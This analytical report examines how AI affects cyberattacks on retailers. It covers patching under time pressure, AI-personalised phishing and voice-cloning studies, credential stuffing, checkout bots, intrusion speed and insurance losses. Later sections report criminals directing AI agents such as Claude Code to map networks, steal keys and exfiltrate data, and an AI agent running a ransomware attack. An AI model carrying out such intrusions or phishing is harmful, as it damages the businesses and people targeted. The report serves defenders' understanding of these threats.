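Small online shops have particular reason to worry because they may use a dozen plug-ins for payments, reviews and delivery, some written by one person in their spare time. Website software and its plug-ins accounted for 206 of the 674 vulnerabilities that Zero Day Clock's sources listed as exploited in the first eight months of 2026, more than any other group. That is about 26 a month, up from about six earlier in the series, while the rate for operating systems hardly changed.

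It is less clear how much this affects companies hit by ransomware. In the second quarter of 2026, 67% of the ransomware cases that Beazley Security handled began with stolen credentials. Its chief executive, Alton Kizziah, said in *AI making security 'noisier' as vulnerability disclosures surge 36%* (Wells, 2026) that AI had made defenders' work noisier without fundamentally changing the attacker's job. He added that attacks using AI were becoming more frequent and more effective.

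One quarter later, exploited services, such as an unpatched application that a company runs on its own server and leaves open to the internet, accounted for 28% of Beazley Security's ransomware cases, up from 14%. Stolen credentials fell to 47%. These shares cover only cases in which investigators could tell how the attacker got in. Beazley Security had noted three months earlier that the share for exploits tends to rise and fall from quarter to quarter, so one doubling does not establish a trend.

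Other firms saw less of a change. Phishing was still the most common way in among Talos's cases for the same quarter (Johnson, 2026, *IR trends Q3 2026*), and Sophos found that the share of attacks beginning with an exploit was falling. Rapid7 found signs of AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked. The true share is likely to be higher, because an exploit written with AI help can look the same as any other. Even so, 8% is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI was behind most attacks by the autumn.

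EconoTimes' *Beazley Finds Ransomware Cases Rose 38% as Exposed Services Were Targeted* (2026) describes a break-in at an unnamed organisation that Beazley Security investigated in September. A system of three AI agents tried about a dozen known exploits, but all of them failed because the organisation had installed the patches. The agents then got in through a configuration mistake in a custom-built application, for which no outside company would have issued a patch. They took source code, private keys and database information. Donoso said that the agents used familiar techniques but found weak servers faster than human teams do.

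In this case, AI saved time mostly in the search for an opening. The agents could test one possible entry point after another without tiring or needing hourly pay. The faster search would not have harmed a company with no openings, but few companies can be sure they have none.

### Old attacks on British shops

The clearest figures on retailers themselves suggest that attackers are using old methods. SonicWall recorded 23.3 million attempts to break into UK retailers between January and September 2026, 169% more than a year earlier, according to SC Media UK's *UK retailers face surge in cyberattacks ahead of holiday shopping season*. The increase implies about 8.7 million attempts in the same months of 2025. TechRadar had reported the numbers a day before SC Media UK, in Fadilpašić's (2026) *Hackers are more excited for Black Friday than UK shoppers*.

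Of the 2026 attempts, 97% targeted web applications, such as a shop's site or customer login page. The most common method, with 10.5 million attempts, was directory traversal, in which an attacker asks a website for files outside the folders it is meant to share. Web developers have known about this method for decades. More than 263,000 attempts, about 1% of the total, used Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and any retailer still vulnerable to it has not installed patches that have been available for about five years.

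Criminals can send this kind of traffic with simple programs that try the same requests at every address on the internet, and they did so long before today's AI models. AI may have helped some of them run more of these programs, but SonicWall's figures contain no evidence of this. The 169% increase could also partly reflect more monitoring, since a company that installs more sensors records more attempts.

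The same pattern appears outside Britain and outside retail. In the first week of September 2026, Zero Day Clock showed attackers trying flaws published as long ago as 2017 against honeypots, which are decoy systems researchers set up to attract attacks. Attackers also target old equipment, including refrigeration controllers, which they appear to have used to send spam (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers abuse refrigeration controllers to send spam and route proxy traffic*).

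This evidence weakens the claim that AI explains the surge in attempted attacks on retailers, but it is much less useful for judging which attacks succeed. Millions of the attempts surely failed against sites that had fixed the flaw years ago, and one criminal with a new exploit can do more damage than all of them.

Spencer Starkey, who runs SonicWall's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said that criminals know retailers are reluctant to take systems offline for patching in the peak quarter. His company sells products that block such attacks, but the change freeze supports his point. This reluctance also helps explain why attackers still try Log4Shell. The old exploit takes little effort to try, and it may still work if a retailer postpones patches every winter and never fully catches up.

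### When patching causes the outage

Retailers have less extra work than the number of published flaws suggests. A company that uses ten Microsoft products still has ten products to update, whether the month's release fixes 100 flaws or 1,000. As SANS pointed out in July, a patch that fixes more flaws shouldn't take much longer to install. Help Net Security expected the workload to stay steady for teams that patch live systems and to roughly double for those who maintain the code. Donoso and his colleagues disagree. He told Reuters that organisations find it really hard to keep up, and Beazley Security thinks most teams need more than a month to install the patches Microsoft now releases each month.

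The biggest change is probably that retailers have less time to test patches. An update can make a database reject requests from an older stock program or prevent a server from restarting. A careful retailer therefore installs a patch on a copy of its systems and checks that customers can still pay before updating the real ones. If attackers may strike within three days, the retailer has to shorten these checks or accept the risk of waiting.

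A run of outages between 11 and 17 November 2026 drew attention to this problem. They hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault led to the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. But the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. According to a report in Claims Journal on 24 November, the director expected more outages as organisations upgraded their systems.

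None of the organisations in that list is a shop, but retailers noticed the outages because they came shortly before Black Friday, as James (2026) reported in *Retailers brace for Black Friday after widespread tech outages*. Even a shop that has stopped making changes to all of its own systems can lose sales when a bank or a web host installs a faulty update.

The online shop in the earlier example makes £60,000 a day in late November, so a ransomware attack that stopped it for a week would cost £420,000. If a hurried patch has a 2% chance of taking the shop offline for one day, the expected cost of patching is £1,200. Patching is worthwhile if it removes more than a one in 350 chance of the attack.

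In February, when the shop makes £20,000 a day, both costs are a third as large, so the break-even chance of an attack is still one in 350. Peak season doesn't by itself make patching a worse choice, because it raises the costs of an attack and a faulty update in the same proportion. A freeze makes sense for a new feature or a redesigned page, which can safely wait until January. It makes much less sense for a flaw that criminals are already exploiting, where the chance of an attack may be well above one in 350. For the thousands of published flaws that nobody will exploit, the chance is close to zero, and the shop is better off waiting. It is hard to tell which kind a flaw is, and Abdullahi (2026) argues in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that severity scores alone are a poor guide.

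## How AI speeds up impersonation, login theft and shopping bots

A retailer that has patched all its software can still lose money if an employee gives a password to the wrong person, or if a criminal logs in with a customer's real password. Patches also don't stop a bot from putting a shop's whole stock of a new games console into shopping baskets. These attacks misuse people, logins and shop functions that are working as intended.

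Impersonation and login theft start fewer of the known breaches at retailers than software flaws do. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers incidents up to November 2025, includes 806 confirmed breaches at retailers. Attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 42% of them, by abusing credentials in 14% and by phishing in 9%. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if someone gained access to data, so a bot that only hoards stock would not appear in these figures.

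### Impersonating a colleague

A help desk's job is to get employees back to work quickly. In late November, a warehouse manager who can't log in may be holding up thousands of parcels, so an urgent call from one is believable. The person answering has only a name, a phone number the caller may have faked, and a story to judge the call by. Criminals used this kind of impersonation against Marks & Spencer and the Co-op in 2025.

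Criminals also call employees while posing as the IT help desk. RH-ISAC's *Extortion in the Enterprise*, which draws on investigations by the security team Unit 42, describes one such group, BlackFile, which has targeted retail and hospitality companies since February 2026. Its callers send employees to an imitation of the company's login page, which captures the password and one-time code. The group may then register its own device on the account to get past later security checks, and search the staff directory for executives to deceive next. It steals data and typically demands a seven-figure sum.

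The steps that RH-ISAC describes require labour but not AI. Jurgen Kutscher of Mandiant, Google's incident response business, told CyberScoop that calling help desks is an extremely powerful method but takes more time and some skill at impersonation. AI could reduce the time and skill needed. A model can look up a target's job, manager and recent projects, write a message in the target's language, and produce a voice with a suitable accent. Unlike a human caller, it can also work on hundreds of targets at once.

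Criminals also impersonate suppliers and executives, often to get a payment instead of a login. A retailer that pays dozens of suppliers before Christmas may not carefully check an email announcing new bank details. In November 2026 American prosecutors accused three men of using deepfakes, AI-made imitations of a real person's voice or appearance, to pose as chief executives and lawyers. Employees wired them more than $129 million, according to *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (Markovic, 2026). If the charges are true, the method can pay very well, but one case can't show how many attempts fail.

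### How well AI-written phishing works

The best evidence on emails comes from *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), in which Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent harmless phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university. For staff with some public information online, an automated system searched the web for each person's email address, wrote a short profile from the results and then wrote an email tailored to it. The system used freely available AI models and cost about $0.03 per email. For comparison, a researcher with phishing expertise wrote personal emails to 100 people, spending seven minutes on each. The remaining staff received one of two generic emails.

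| Type of email | Emails sent | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personal, written by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personal, written by an expert | 100 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |

The AI's generic email did no better than the old human template, so fluent writing alone didn't increase clicks. Personal details did, but probably by less than the table suggests, because most people who got a generic email had no public information online and may differ from those who did. In the subgroups that did have such information, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked on a generic email. Compared with those rates, personal details roughly doubled the number of clicks.

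The expert's emails were much better than the AI's but took much longer to write. The expert spent seven minutes on each email and had a 24.2% click rate, which is one click for every 29 minutes of work. Each click on the AI's emails cost about 30 cents. Writing to all 3,310 people by hand would have taken the expert nearly ten working weeks.

This matters less to a criminal who wants to break into one large retailer, where a skilled person would probably get several clicks from a day's work. It matters more for small shops, because a criminal might not think a shop with 15 employees is worth a day's work but may well spend 45 cents on it.

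The university had warned its staff a week before the experiment to expect phishing tests, which probably lowered the click rates. But it had set its spam filter to let the emails through, and normal filtering might have stopped many of them. The researchers counted clicks, not stolen passwords, and some people who click on a link will notice something wrong with the login page.

Personalisation also depends on what is online about the target. Nearly half of the university's employees had no public information that the system could use, and the share is probably higher among shop and warehouse workers. But the people with the longest profiles were the least likely to click. The AI tended to reuse fewer of their details in its emails, and they may also be more wary.

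An older experiment produced much higher rates. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, divided 101 people into four groups. Of those who received ordinary phishing emails, 12% clicked, compared with 54% for personalized emails written by human experts, 54% for personalized emails written by AI and 56% for AI emails that a person had improved. The study was published in 2026 but used models from 2024, so it shows what AI could already do then.

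The participants had signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails" and had told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field. That probably explains much of the gap between 54% and the 10% in Germany, where nobody had asked for the messages. The German result is a better guide to what a retailer's staff would do. Neither experiment used models close to the strongest of late 2026, so the human expert's lead over AI in Germany may have narrowed.

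AI can also detect these emails. In the same article, a 2024 model classified 381 emails with 97.25% accuracy and flagged no genuine ones. The test did not include criminals adapting their emails to get past the filter, as they would in practice.

### How well cloned voices work

A voice call puts more pressure on the target than an email, which the target has time to reread or discuss with a colleague. In phishing simulations, Verizon found that the median click rate for calls and text messages was 40% higher than for email. If an email fooled 5% of staff, a call or text would fool about 7%. The 40% figure comes from only a few dozen campaigns.

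*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,100 American adults. Each heard a recording or read a transcript of a scam call, performed by a person or one of six AI voice models, and rated how likely they would be to do what the caller asked. Across the AI calls, 16.5% said they would comply or were unsure. The rate rose to 36.1% when a cloned voice played a sister in distress, and was much lower for calls about a problem with a bank card or email account.

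Those account calls are the closest in the survey to BlackFile's method, so the result is mildly reassuring for retailers. But employees expect to hear from IT sometimes, and a caller who knows their manager's name has an advantage that the survey did not test. People may also behave differently on a live call than they predict in a questionnaire. Counting "unsure" as compliance also makes the rates look higher.

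The strongest predictor of compliance in the survey was how persuasive the caller seemed, whether or not the listener thought the voice was human. The researchers concluded that the main danger is cheap automation, not a new power of persuasion. Their summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, estimates that a human caller paid American wages would lose $27 an hour, while the AI voices that were profitable would earn $1 to $3 an hour. Building the system would cost about another $16,000.

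These sums are for scams against consumers. A gang hoping for a seven-figure ransom can afford to pay a good human caller for weeks, so the savings from AI have little effect on whether it attacks a national chain. As with email, cheaper calls mostly increase the number of companies worth targeting.

People can't reliably recognise a fake voice by ear. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners took a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people who played an online listening game. The players recognised 71.2% of the fake voices overall, but 61.3% of those made with commercial tools. They also mistook more than a third of real voices for fakes. Players of a similar game in 2021 recognised a similar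 share of fakes (72.9%) but made fewer mistakes about real voices.

Mistaking real voices for fakes is a serious problem for a help desk. Suppose it takes 1,000 calls, ten of them from criminals using AI voices. Staff who performed like the players would catch seven of the ten, but they would also suspect about 355 genuine colleagues. Only about one in 50 suspected callers would be a criminal, and staff would soon stop acting on their suspicions. Half of the clips in the game were fake, so staff who rarely hear a fake would probably suspect fewer callers than the players did and let more criminals through.

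Training people to recognize fake speech doesn't help much. The players, who were told after every clip whether they had been right, improved from 67% accuracy in their first five rounds to 71% after 15, and then levelled off. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026) reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake speech without making them better at identifying it.

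Many callers also don't need a cloned voice, because the help desk in a chain with 10,000 employees doesn't know what a particular store manager sounds like. Any convincing voice will do. A clone is more useful for imitating an executive whose voice staff know from company meetings. *How to stop AI voice clones from bypassing your security perimeter* (McWalters, 2026) gives the example of a familiar executive who calls in a hurry, locked out of an account with a deal about to close. Until recently, delays in generating the speech made such a conversation difficult. In 2025, NCC Group showed that it could clone a voice in real time from a few minutes of audio (ThaiCERT, *Researchers Warn AI Can Clone Voices Within Minutes*, 2025).

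The deception is most likely to fail when the help desk asks for something a voice can't supply. RH-ISAC advises phone staff to listen for vague answers to identity questions and for pressure to act immediately. Criminals can use AI to prepare answers about public facts, such as a manager's name, but they can't answer when the help desk calls the real employee's own phone, unless they also control that phone.

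### How common AI is in real impersonation attacks

Voice phishing was growing before there was good evidence that AI contributed much to it. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that voice phishing started 11% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, second only to exploited vulnerabilities, while email phishing fell to 6%. Kutscher attributes the shift to better automatic protection against malicious emails. Mandiant saw criminals using AI in several ways that year, but did not consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI".

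Cisco's incident response team saw a different mix. In the first quarter of 2026, attackers got in through phishing in over a third of the cases where the team could establish the entry point, according to Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q1 2026* (2026). Each firm sees only its own clients, and Mandiant handles many espionage cases, so the two sets of figures can't show whether telephone calls are replacing emails overall.

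Scam attempts using fake voices were common by autumn 2026. *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls* (Kobie, 2026) cites a survey by the research company Gartner in which 41% of security chiefs said that deepfakes had targeted their organisations in the past year. JPMorganChase's *AI is making social engineering easier than ever* (2026) also warns of a rise in calls that use cloned voices to imitate trusted contacts. The survey counts attempts whether or not they succeeded, so it could overstate the damage. It could also miss the most successful calls, because it includes only those that somebody recognised as fakes.

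### Trying stolen passwords on customers' accounts

Many people use the same password on several websites. When criminals steal a list of email addresses and passwords from one site, they can try the same pairs at an online shop. Security specialists call this credential stuffing. It can work even if the shop's own systems are secure, because the passwords leaked elsewhere and the criminals log in with the correct ones.

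Only a small share of the passwords needs to work. If a criminal tries a million username and password pairs and one in 200 still works, the criminal gets into 5,000 accounts. Each account may hold loyalty points, a gift card balance, a saved payment card and a home address. The criminal can spend the balance, have goods sent to another address or sell the login.

Trying one password every ten seconds, a person working nonstop would need about four months to get through the million. A simple program can do it in hours, and criminals have used such programs for many years. Shops respond by blocking an internet address after too many failed logins, so criminals spread their attempts over thousands of addresses and make each attempt look as if it comes from an ordinary browser. In 2025, 41% of the bot attacks recorded in Thales' *Bad Bot Report* (2026) posed as Google's Chrome.

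An ordinary login program stops working when a shop moves a button or adds a step to its login page, and somebody has to rewrite it. An AI agent can look at the new page and work out what to do, so attacking hundreds of small shops with different websites takes less work. Criminals still need passwords that work, so the supply of reused passwords limits how many accounts they can get into.

Financial services are the main target of account takeovers, with 46% of attempts in 2025, according to Thales. Retail and every other industry together made up the other 54%. A stolen customer account also does a retailer less damage than a stolen employee account. The retailer may have to refund orders and calm angry customers, but the thief usually can't shut down the tills. The greater danger to sales is that millions of login attempts could slow the website on its busiest day.

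Fake shops are another source of stolen passwords. *AI-Powered Black Friday Scams Raise Enterprise Security Risk* (Underhill, 2026) lists fraudulent retail websites among the season's AI-powered threats. A model can quickly produce a convincing copy of a brand's website, including product descriptions and customer reviews. Shoppers who use it may lose their money and card details, and some will blame the real brand. The copy doesn't touch the real retailer's systems, but a shopper who enters an email address and password they already use elsewhere may give away the login to a real account.

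### Bots at the checkout

Some bots use a shop's basket, discount box and price list as any customer can, but far more often and without needing an account or password. Security companies call this business logic abuse because the bots exploit the shop's own rules.

- **Stock hoarding.** Many shops reserve an item for a few minutes once it is in a basket. A bot can fill hundreds of baskets and renew them as they expire, so that customers see the product as sold out. A reseller can meanwhile offer it elsewhere at a higher price and complete the purchase only after finding a buyer.
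- **Gift card and coupon abuse.** Bots test large numbers of possible gift card numbers to find cards with money on them, or open new accounts repeatedly to claim a discount meant for first-time customers.
- **Price scraping.** A competitor or reseller copies thousands of prices at short intervals, to undercut the shop or to spot a bargain worth reselling.

The cost to the retailer varies greatly among these uses of bots. When a reseller buys up a popular console, the retailer still gets its full price, and the disappointed customers bear most of the harm. If bots hold items in their baskets and abandon them at midnight, after the sale has ended, the retailer also loses those sales. Stolen gift card balances are a direct loss to the customer or the shop. Price scraping is often legal, and many shops do it to one another, but it takes up computing capacity when they need it most.

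The Thales warning of 16 November 2026 was about attackers who impersonate employees and systems to hoard stock and trigger deliveries before fraud checks can react. Toneguzzi lists the figures behind it: bad bots made up 41% of the retail web traffic Thales observed, and retail received 20% of all AI-driven bot attacks and 24% of all business logic abuse, more than any other industry.

Thales, which sells protection against bots, estimates that bad bots make up 40% of traffic across the whole internet, so retail is about average. The 20% figure is the share of AI-driven attacks that were aimed at retailers, not the share of attacks on retailers that used AI. The data cover 2025, so they can't show what happened in the weeks before Black Friday 2026.

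Bots' share of traffic can also be much larger than their share of visitors. Suppose a customer views 20 pages and a bot checks 5,000 prices an hour. In a day, the bot requests 120,000 pages, the same number as 6,000 customers. A few busy scrapers could therefore produce a large part of the 41% without reducing the stock available to customers.

Thales also reported that AI-enabled bot attacks grew 12.5-fold in 2025, but some of that growth may come from counting more bots, because the company expanded its coverage of AI bots that year (Thales, 2026). It classed 42% of all bot attacks as simple, which suggests that many attacks still use cheap, older programs.

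An independent count would be more convincing, but outsiders can't easily see a shop's traffic. Most companies that can compare many shops host or protect them. Their clients may have bought protection because they already had a bot problem, in which case the average shop would see fewer bad bots than Thales does.

### When the bot is a customer

Shopping agents are AI agents that compare products, fill a basket and sometimes pay on behalf of a real customer. Because of them, a shop can no longer safely assume that most visitors that behave like machines are malicious, apart from a few well-known search engines. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* describes AI agents as a third category of automated traffic beside good and bad bots, and explains that honest and malicious automation use similar channels and infrastructure. Chang (2026), who runs Thales's application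 security products, also warns that malicious traffic is getting harder to spot.

A genuine order placed by an AI shopping agent can look like an attack. For example, a customer might tell an agent to buy a pair of size 6 boots when the price falls below £80. The agent checks the price every few minutes, as a scraper does. When the price drops, it logs in to the customer's account from a data centre in another country, as a criminal with a stolen password might. It then goes straight to the checkout without looking at anything else, as hoarding bots typically do.

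The same agent can also do harm if its owner asks it to. One customer might tell it to buy a single console, while another might tell it to reserve 50. A shop that approves or bans particular agents will therefore still make mistakes, because it can't see their instructions. Agents could identify themselves to the shop, but a bad bot could make the same claim unless the shop can verify it.

Blocking every automated visitor is safe only if few of them are shopping for customers. Suppose an order from a genuine customer's agent brings £20 in profit and a bad bot costs the shop £5 in lost sales and computing. Blocking then pays only if more than four in five automated visitors are bad. For a limited release, where one bot can lock up stock worth thousands of pounds, blocking pays at a much lower share of bad bots. A retailer would do better to strictly limit how many consoles one visitor can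 reserve and let agents browse its winter boots freely.

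## How fast intruders move from break-in to ransom demand

A stolen password or a working exploit usually gets a criminal into one account or one computer, which is rarely enough to stop a retailer from trading. The harm depends on what the intruder can do before somebody notices. In 2025 criminals completed several of the steps after the break-in much faster than in 2024, and some security companies attribute the change to AI.

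### The steps after entry

An intruder looking for accounts with more access usually tries to get into the directory server early. This server lists every user and controls what each one may open, so anyone who controls it can reach almost everything else.

After gaining wider access rights, the intruder copies data out of the network and then attacks the systems the retailer needs to recover. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups in 2025 targeted backups, login systems and the software that runs many virtual computers on one physical machine. A retailer may run its website, stock database and till software on such a machine. If the intruder locks the machine's storage, all of them stop at once, and if the backups are gone too, the retailer has to pay the ransom or rebuild.

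Some criminals research how much ransom to demand. A group called Interlock searched stolen files for victims' insurance policies, according to Claims Journal's *Cyber Claims Data Shows ‘New Economics’ of Cybercrime*, which summarises the insurer Resilience's claims for 2025. The group could then demand as much as possible while staying below the policy's limit.

*Nowhere, man* (Sophos, 2026) reports that criminals launched 88% of ransomware outside working hours, defined as 8am to 6pm from Monday to Friday. Those off-hours make up about 70% of the week, so criminals prefer them, but less strongly than the 88% suggests. Part of the delay before an attack is therefore deliberate, and AI does not shorten it. An intruder who is ready at noon, for example, may wait until midnight.

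### How long each step takes

Four companies that investigate break-ins published timings in 2026:

- CrowdStrike (2026) measured how long criminals took to get from the first computer to another one. The average was 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike calls this a 65% increase in speed, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024.
- Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) covers more than 750 incidents. In the fastest cases, intruders began stealing data 72 minutes after entry.
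- Sophos studied 661 cases and found a median of 3.4 hours between entry and the first attempt on the directory server. That was 70% less than the year before, when it must have been about 11 hours. Data theft came about 79 hours after the start of the attack.
- Mandiant found that intruders spent a median of 14 days inside a network before anyone noticed, up from 11 days.

The gap between 72 minutes and 79 hours is smaller than it looks. KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) gives the 72 minutes for only the fastest quarter of intrusions, down from 285 minutes a year earlier. Some of the other intrusions may have taken days. Sophos also has smaller clients, and more than half of the organisations in its sample had 250 employees or fewer, so its figures are the best guide to the smaller retailers in CFC's warning.

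Mandiant's rising figure is also consistent with the other three. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to spies and to North Koreans who take remote IT jobs. Both groups want to stay hidden for as long as possible, while a ransomware gang has to reveal itself to get paid.

All four firms sell security services, and each firm's message fits what it sells. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks offer automated detection, and both conclude that defenders must react at machine speed. Sophos offers round-the-clock monitoring and stresses ordinary precautions. These figures may also leave out companies that stop an intruder in the first ten minutes, because those companies may never call an investigator.

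The fall in Sophos's median could matter a great deal to a shop without night staff. If an intruder gets in at 11pm and takes 11 hours to try the directory server, the attempt comes at 10am, when somebody may notice. At the newer pace, it comes at about 2:24am. A break-in around 11pm is likely, since 37% of the attacks that Sophos could date to the hour started between 11pm and 3am, more than twice the share expected if they were spread evenly over the day.

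Intruders also succeed because victims detect them late. In Sophos's cases, victims typically had more than three days to notice the intruder before data was stolen, but noticed about two hours after the theft. Palo Alto Networks often found evidence of the intrusion in the logs afterwards. During the attack, the victim's staff had been trying to piece that evidence together from several unconnected systems.

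### Whether the speed-up began with AI

The steepest fall in any of these reports is in the time between a break-in and the "hand-off", Mandiant's term for when an access broker or similar group passes its access to a second gang. The median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

Kutscher attributes the 22-second hand-off to the first group often installing the second group's malicious software during the break-in, which leaves nothing to sell or arrange afterward. Two gangs can agree to work this way without any AI. SecurityWeek's *Initial Access Handoff Shrinks From Hours to 22 Seconds* (2026) reports that the time has been falling steadily since 2023, long before anyone had documented an AI agent running an intrusion. The figure also describes few cases. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that only 9% of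 Mandiant's investigations in 2025 involved a hand-off, up from 4% in 2022.

Retailers used to have some hours between a malware alert on a single shop computer and the hand-off to a more dangerous group. If they now wait until morning to respond, that group may already be active.

Attacks can also get faster because criminals choose different targets. CrowdStrike's (2026) report on the 12 months to the end of June 2026 describes a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. The group specialises in deceiving employees by telephone and taking data from online business software. Once it has the right login, it can reach the data without having to move through the victim's network.

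More attacks of this type would lower the average time even if no attacker did the same job faster. If eight out of ten attacks take five hours and two take ten minutes, the average is about four hours. If five take five hours and five take ten minutes, the average drops by more than a third, to about two hours and 35 minutes.

CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks both say that AI is speeding up intrusions, and Palo Alto Networks has seen criminals use it for research, phishing and writing scripts. This plausibly saves time, since an intruder no longer has to stop and read the manual for an unfamiliar system. But neither company has published figures comparing intrusions that used AI with those that didn't. Both compare 2025 with only one earlier year, which is too short a period to show whether intrusion times began falling before criminals had capable models. Sophos studied almost the same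 months as Palo Alto Networks and concluded that intruders were mostly using the same tools and methods as before.

These annual reports also stop at the end of 2025 or earlier, so they don't cover the stronger models of 2026. The newer CrowdStrike report includes 2026, but its quickest published case, at just under five minutes, is no faster than one from 2025 in which theft began within four minutes. Comparing its totals with those in earlier editions wouldn't help much. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike used to count only intrusions with a person at the keyboard and now counts automated attacks too.

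### What AI agents do inside a network

AI companies can see what criminals ask a model to do, which investigators usually can't. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Two thirds of the account holders had used Anthropic's Claude models to develop malicious software. Only 54 account holders, or 6.5%, had used Claude to move through a victim's network.

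AI, then, helped most of these people only before the break-in, though this was starting to change. The share of accounts that Anthropic scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, and more requests concerned work inside a network the user had already entered. Anthropic acknowledges that better detection may explain part of the rise. The sample also excludes people who used another company's model or used Claude without being caught.

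Some criminals and spies had gone much further. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described an extortion case involving its programming agent, Claude Code. In November, it disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it suspects is state-sponsored. According to Guru and colleagues, the agent in that campaign mapped the victims' systems, broke into a web server, collected the keys it found there and used them to reach other systems. It then sorted and compressed tens of thousands of records. People set the goals and directed the final download.

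Insurers have cited this campaign as a sign of attacks to come, sometimes inaccurately. Chubb wrongly describes Anthropic as the victim, when the attackers used Anthropic's model against other organisations. Chubb also says that criminals with AI now compromise multiple systems within minutes, leaving people almost no chance to intervene. It doesn't say how many of its insurance claims involved attacks that fast.

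By 2026 ordinary criminals were working in a similar way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Several cases involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it. In one, the intruders used a single stolen login token to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they broke into a supplier of online software and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also copied login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

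At least two of the victims were retailers. One attacker spent about three weeks using an AI account key stolen from another victim, and compromised a French retail chain during that time. A group of Chinese-speaking operators, including two computing students, got into another retailer's live systems and showed that they could alter them. Anthropic names neither company. An intruder who can alter live systems could stop sales, though Anthropic doesn't report that this group did.

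The increase in victims per criminal may matter more than any change in the time spent on each one. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist, apparently working alone, who got into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations in 2026 and tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would let the intruder back in. A person without AI could have done any of this to one organisation, but probably not to 14 in the same campaign. This fits the third meaning of "faster", in which the same people carry out more attacks at once.

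People still chose the targets, reviewed the stolen material and decided how to make money from it. Anthropic warns against treating an agent's independence as a measure of harm, because people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. None of the cases depended on a wholly new technique. Only one case involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and it involved copying a model's abilities rather than a break-in. Anthropic has an interest in reporting this, since it sells those models and describes their safeguards as effective.

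The best-known case of AI-run ransomware is JADEPUFFER, the campaign in which an attacking program repeatedly corrected its own failed code. The Next Web's *An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack* (2026) adds that the agent took 31 seconds to work out why a login had failed, and that it encrypted 1,342 configuration records. It never saved the decryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the data even by paying. This also hurts the criminal's business, because companies stop paying gangs that can't restore their systems.

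The agent was probably less independent than Sysdig and Resilience suggested. CyberScoop reports that the agent did not carry out every step, and ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* says the agent still needed human involvement.

### Whether attacks now cause larger losses

Reuters called the attacks "more potent" as well as faster. If that were true of attacks in general, insurance claims should show higher losses, unless defences had improved at least as much.

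Losses per policyholder fell about 17% in 2025 at Coalition, a cyber insurer with more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) reports that the frequency of Coalition's claims rose 3%, to 1.54% of policyholders, while the average loss per claim fell 19%, to $116,000. That works out to about $1,790 per policyholder.

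Similarly, the average ransomware loss fell 19%, to $262,000, and the frequency barely changed. Ransomware made up 21% of Coalition's claims, but these averages suggest it caused nearly half of the total cost. Companies with revenue below $25 million, which would include most independent shops, lost $77,000 on average, down 15%.

However, the average ransom demand rose 47%, to over $1 million. Most victims (86%) refused to pay, and the rest paid an average of $355,000 after negotiation. A demand reflects what a criminal hopes to get, so the increase is weak evidence that attacks had become more harmful.

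Coalition credits better security and quicker response for the fall in losses. It sells security services as well as insurance, so it has an interest in believing they work. If it is right, attacks may have become more capable while defences improved even more. A retailer that hadn't improved its defences would then be worse off than these averages suggest.

Among Chubb's American clients, average losses stayed stable for small and medium-sized companies but rose considerably for mid-sized ones and even more for the largest. Chubb attributes the increases partly to business interruption and the growing cost of lawsuits over data. The two insurers seem to disagree about larger companies, because Coalition's average loss also fell among clients with revenue above $100 million. However, Chubb describes a trend over several years, while Coalition compares only two. Both found that small companies'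 average losses were not rising.

Resilience's retail clients went from no material losses in 2024 to the second-highest average loss of any industry in 2025. The increase came mainly from one criminal group's campaign, which began with large British retailers in May 2025. A few very expensive attacks can raise an industry's average loss sharply without changing the risk for a typical shop.

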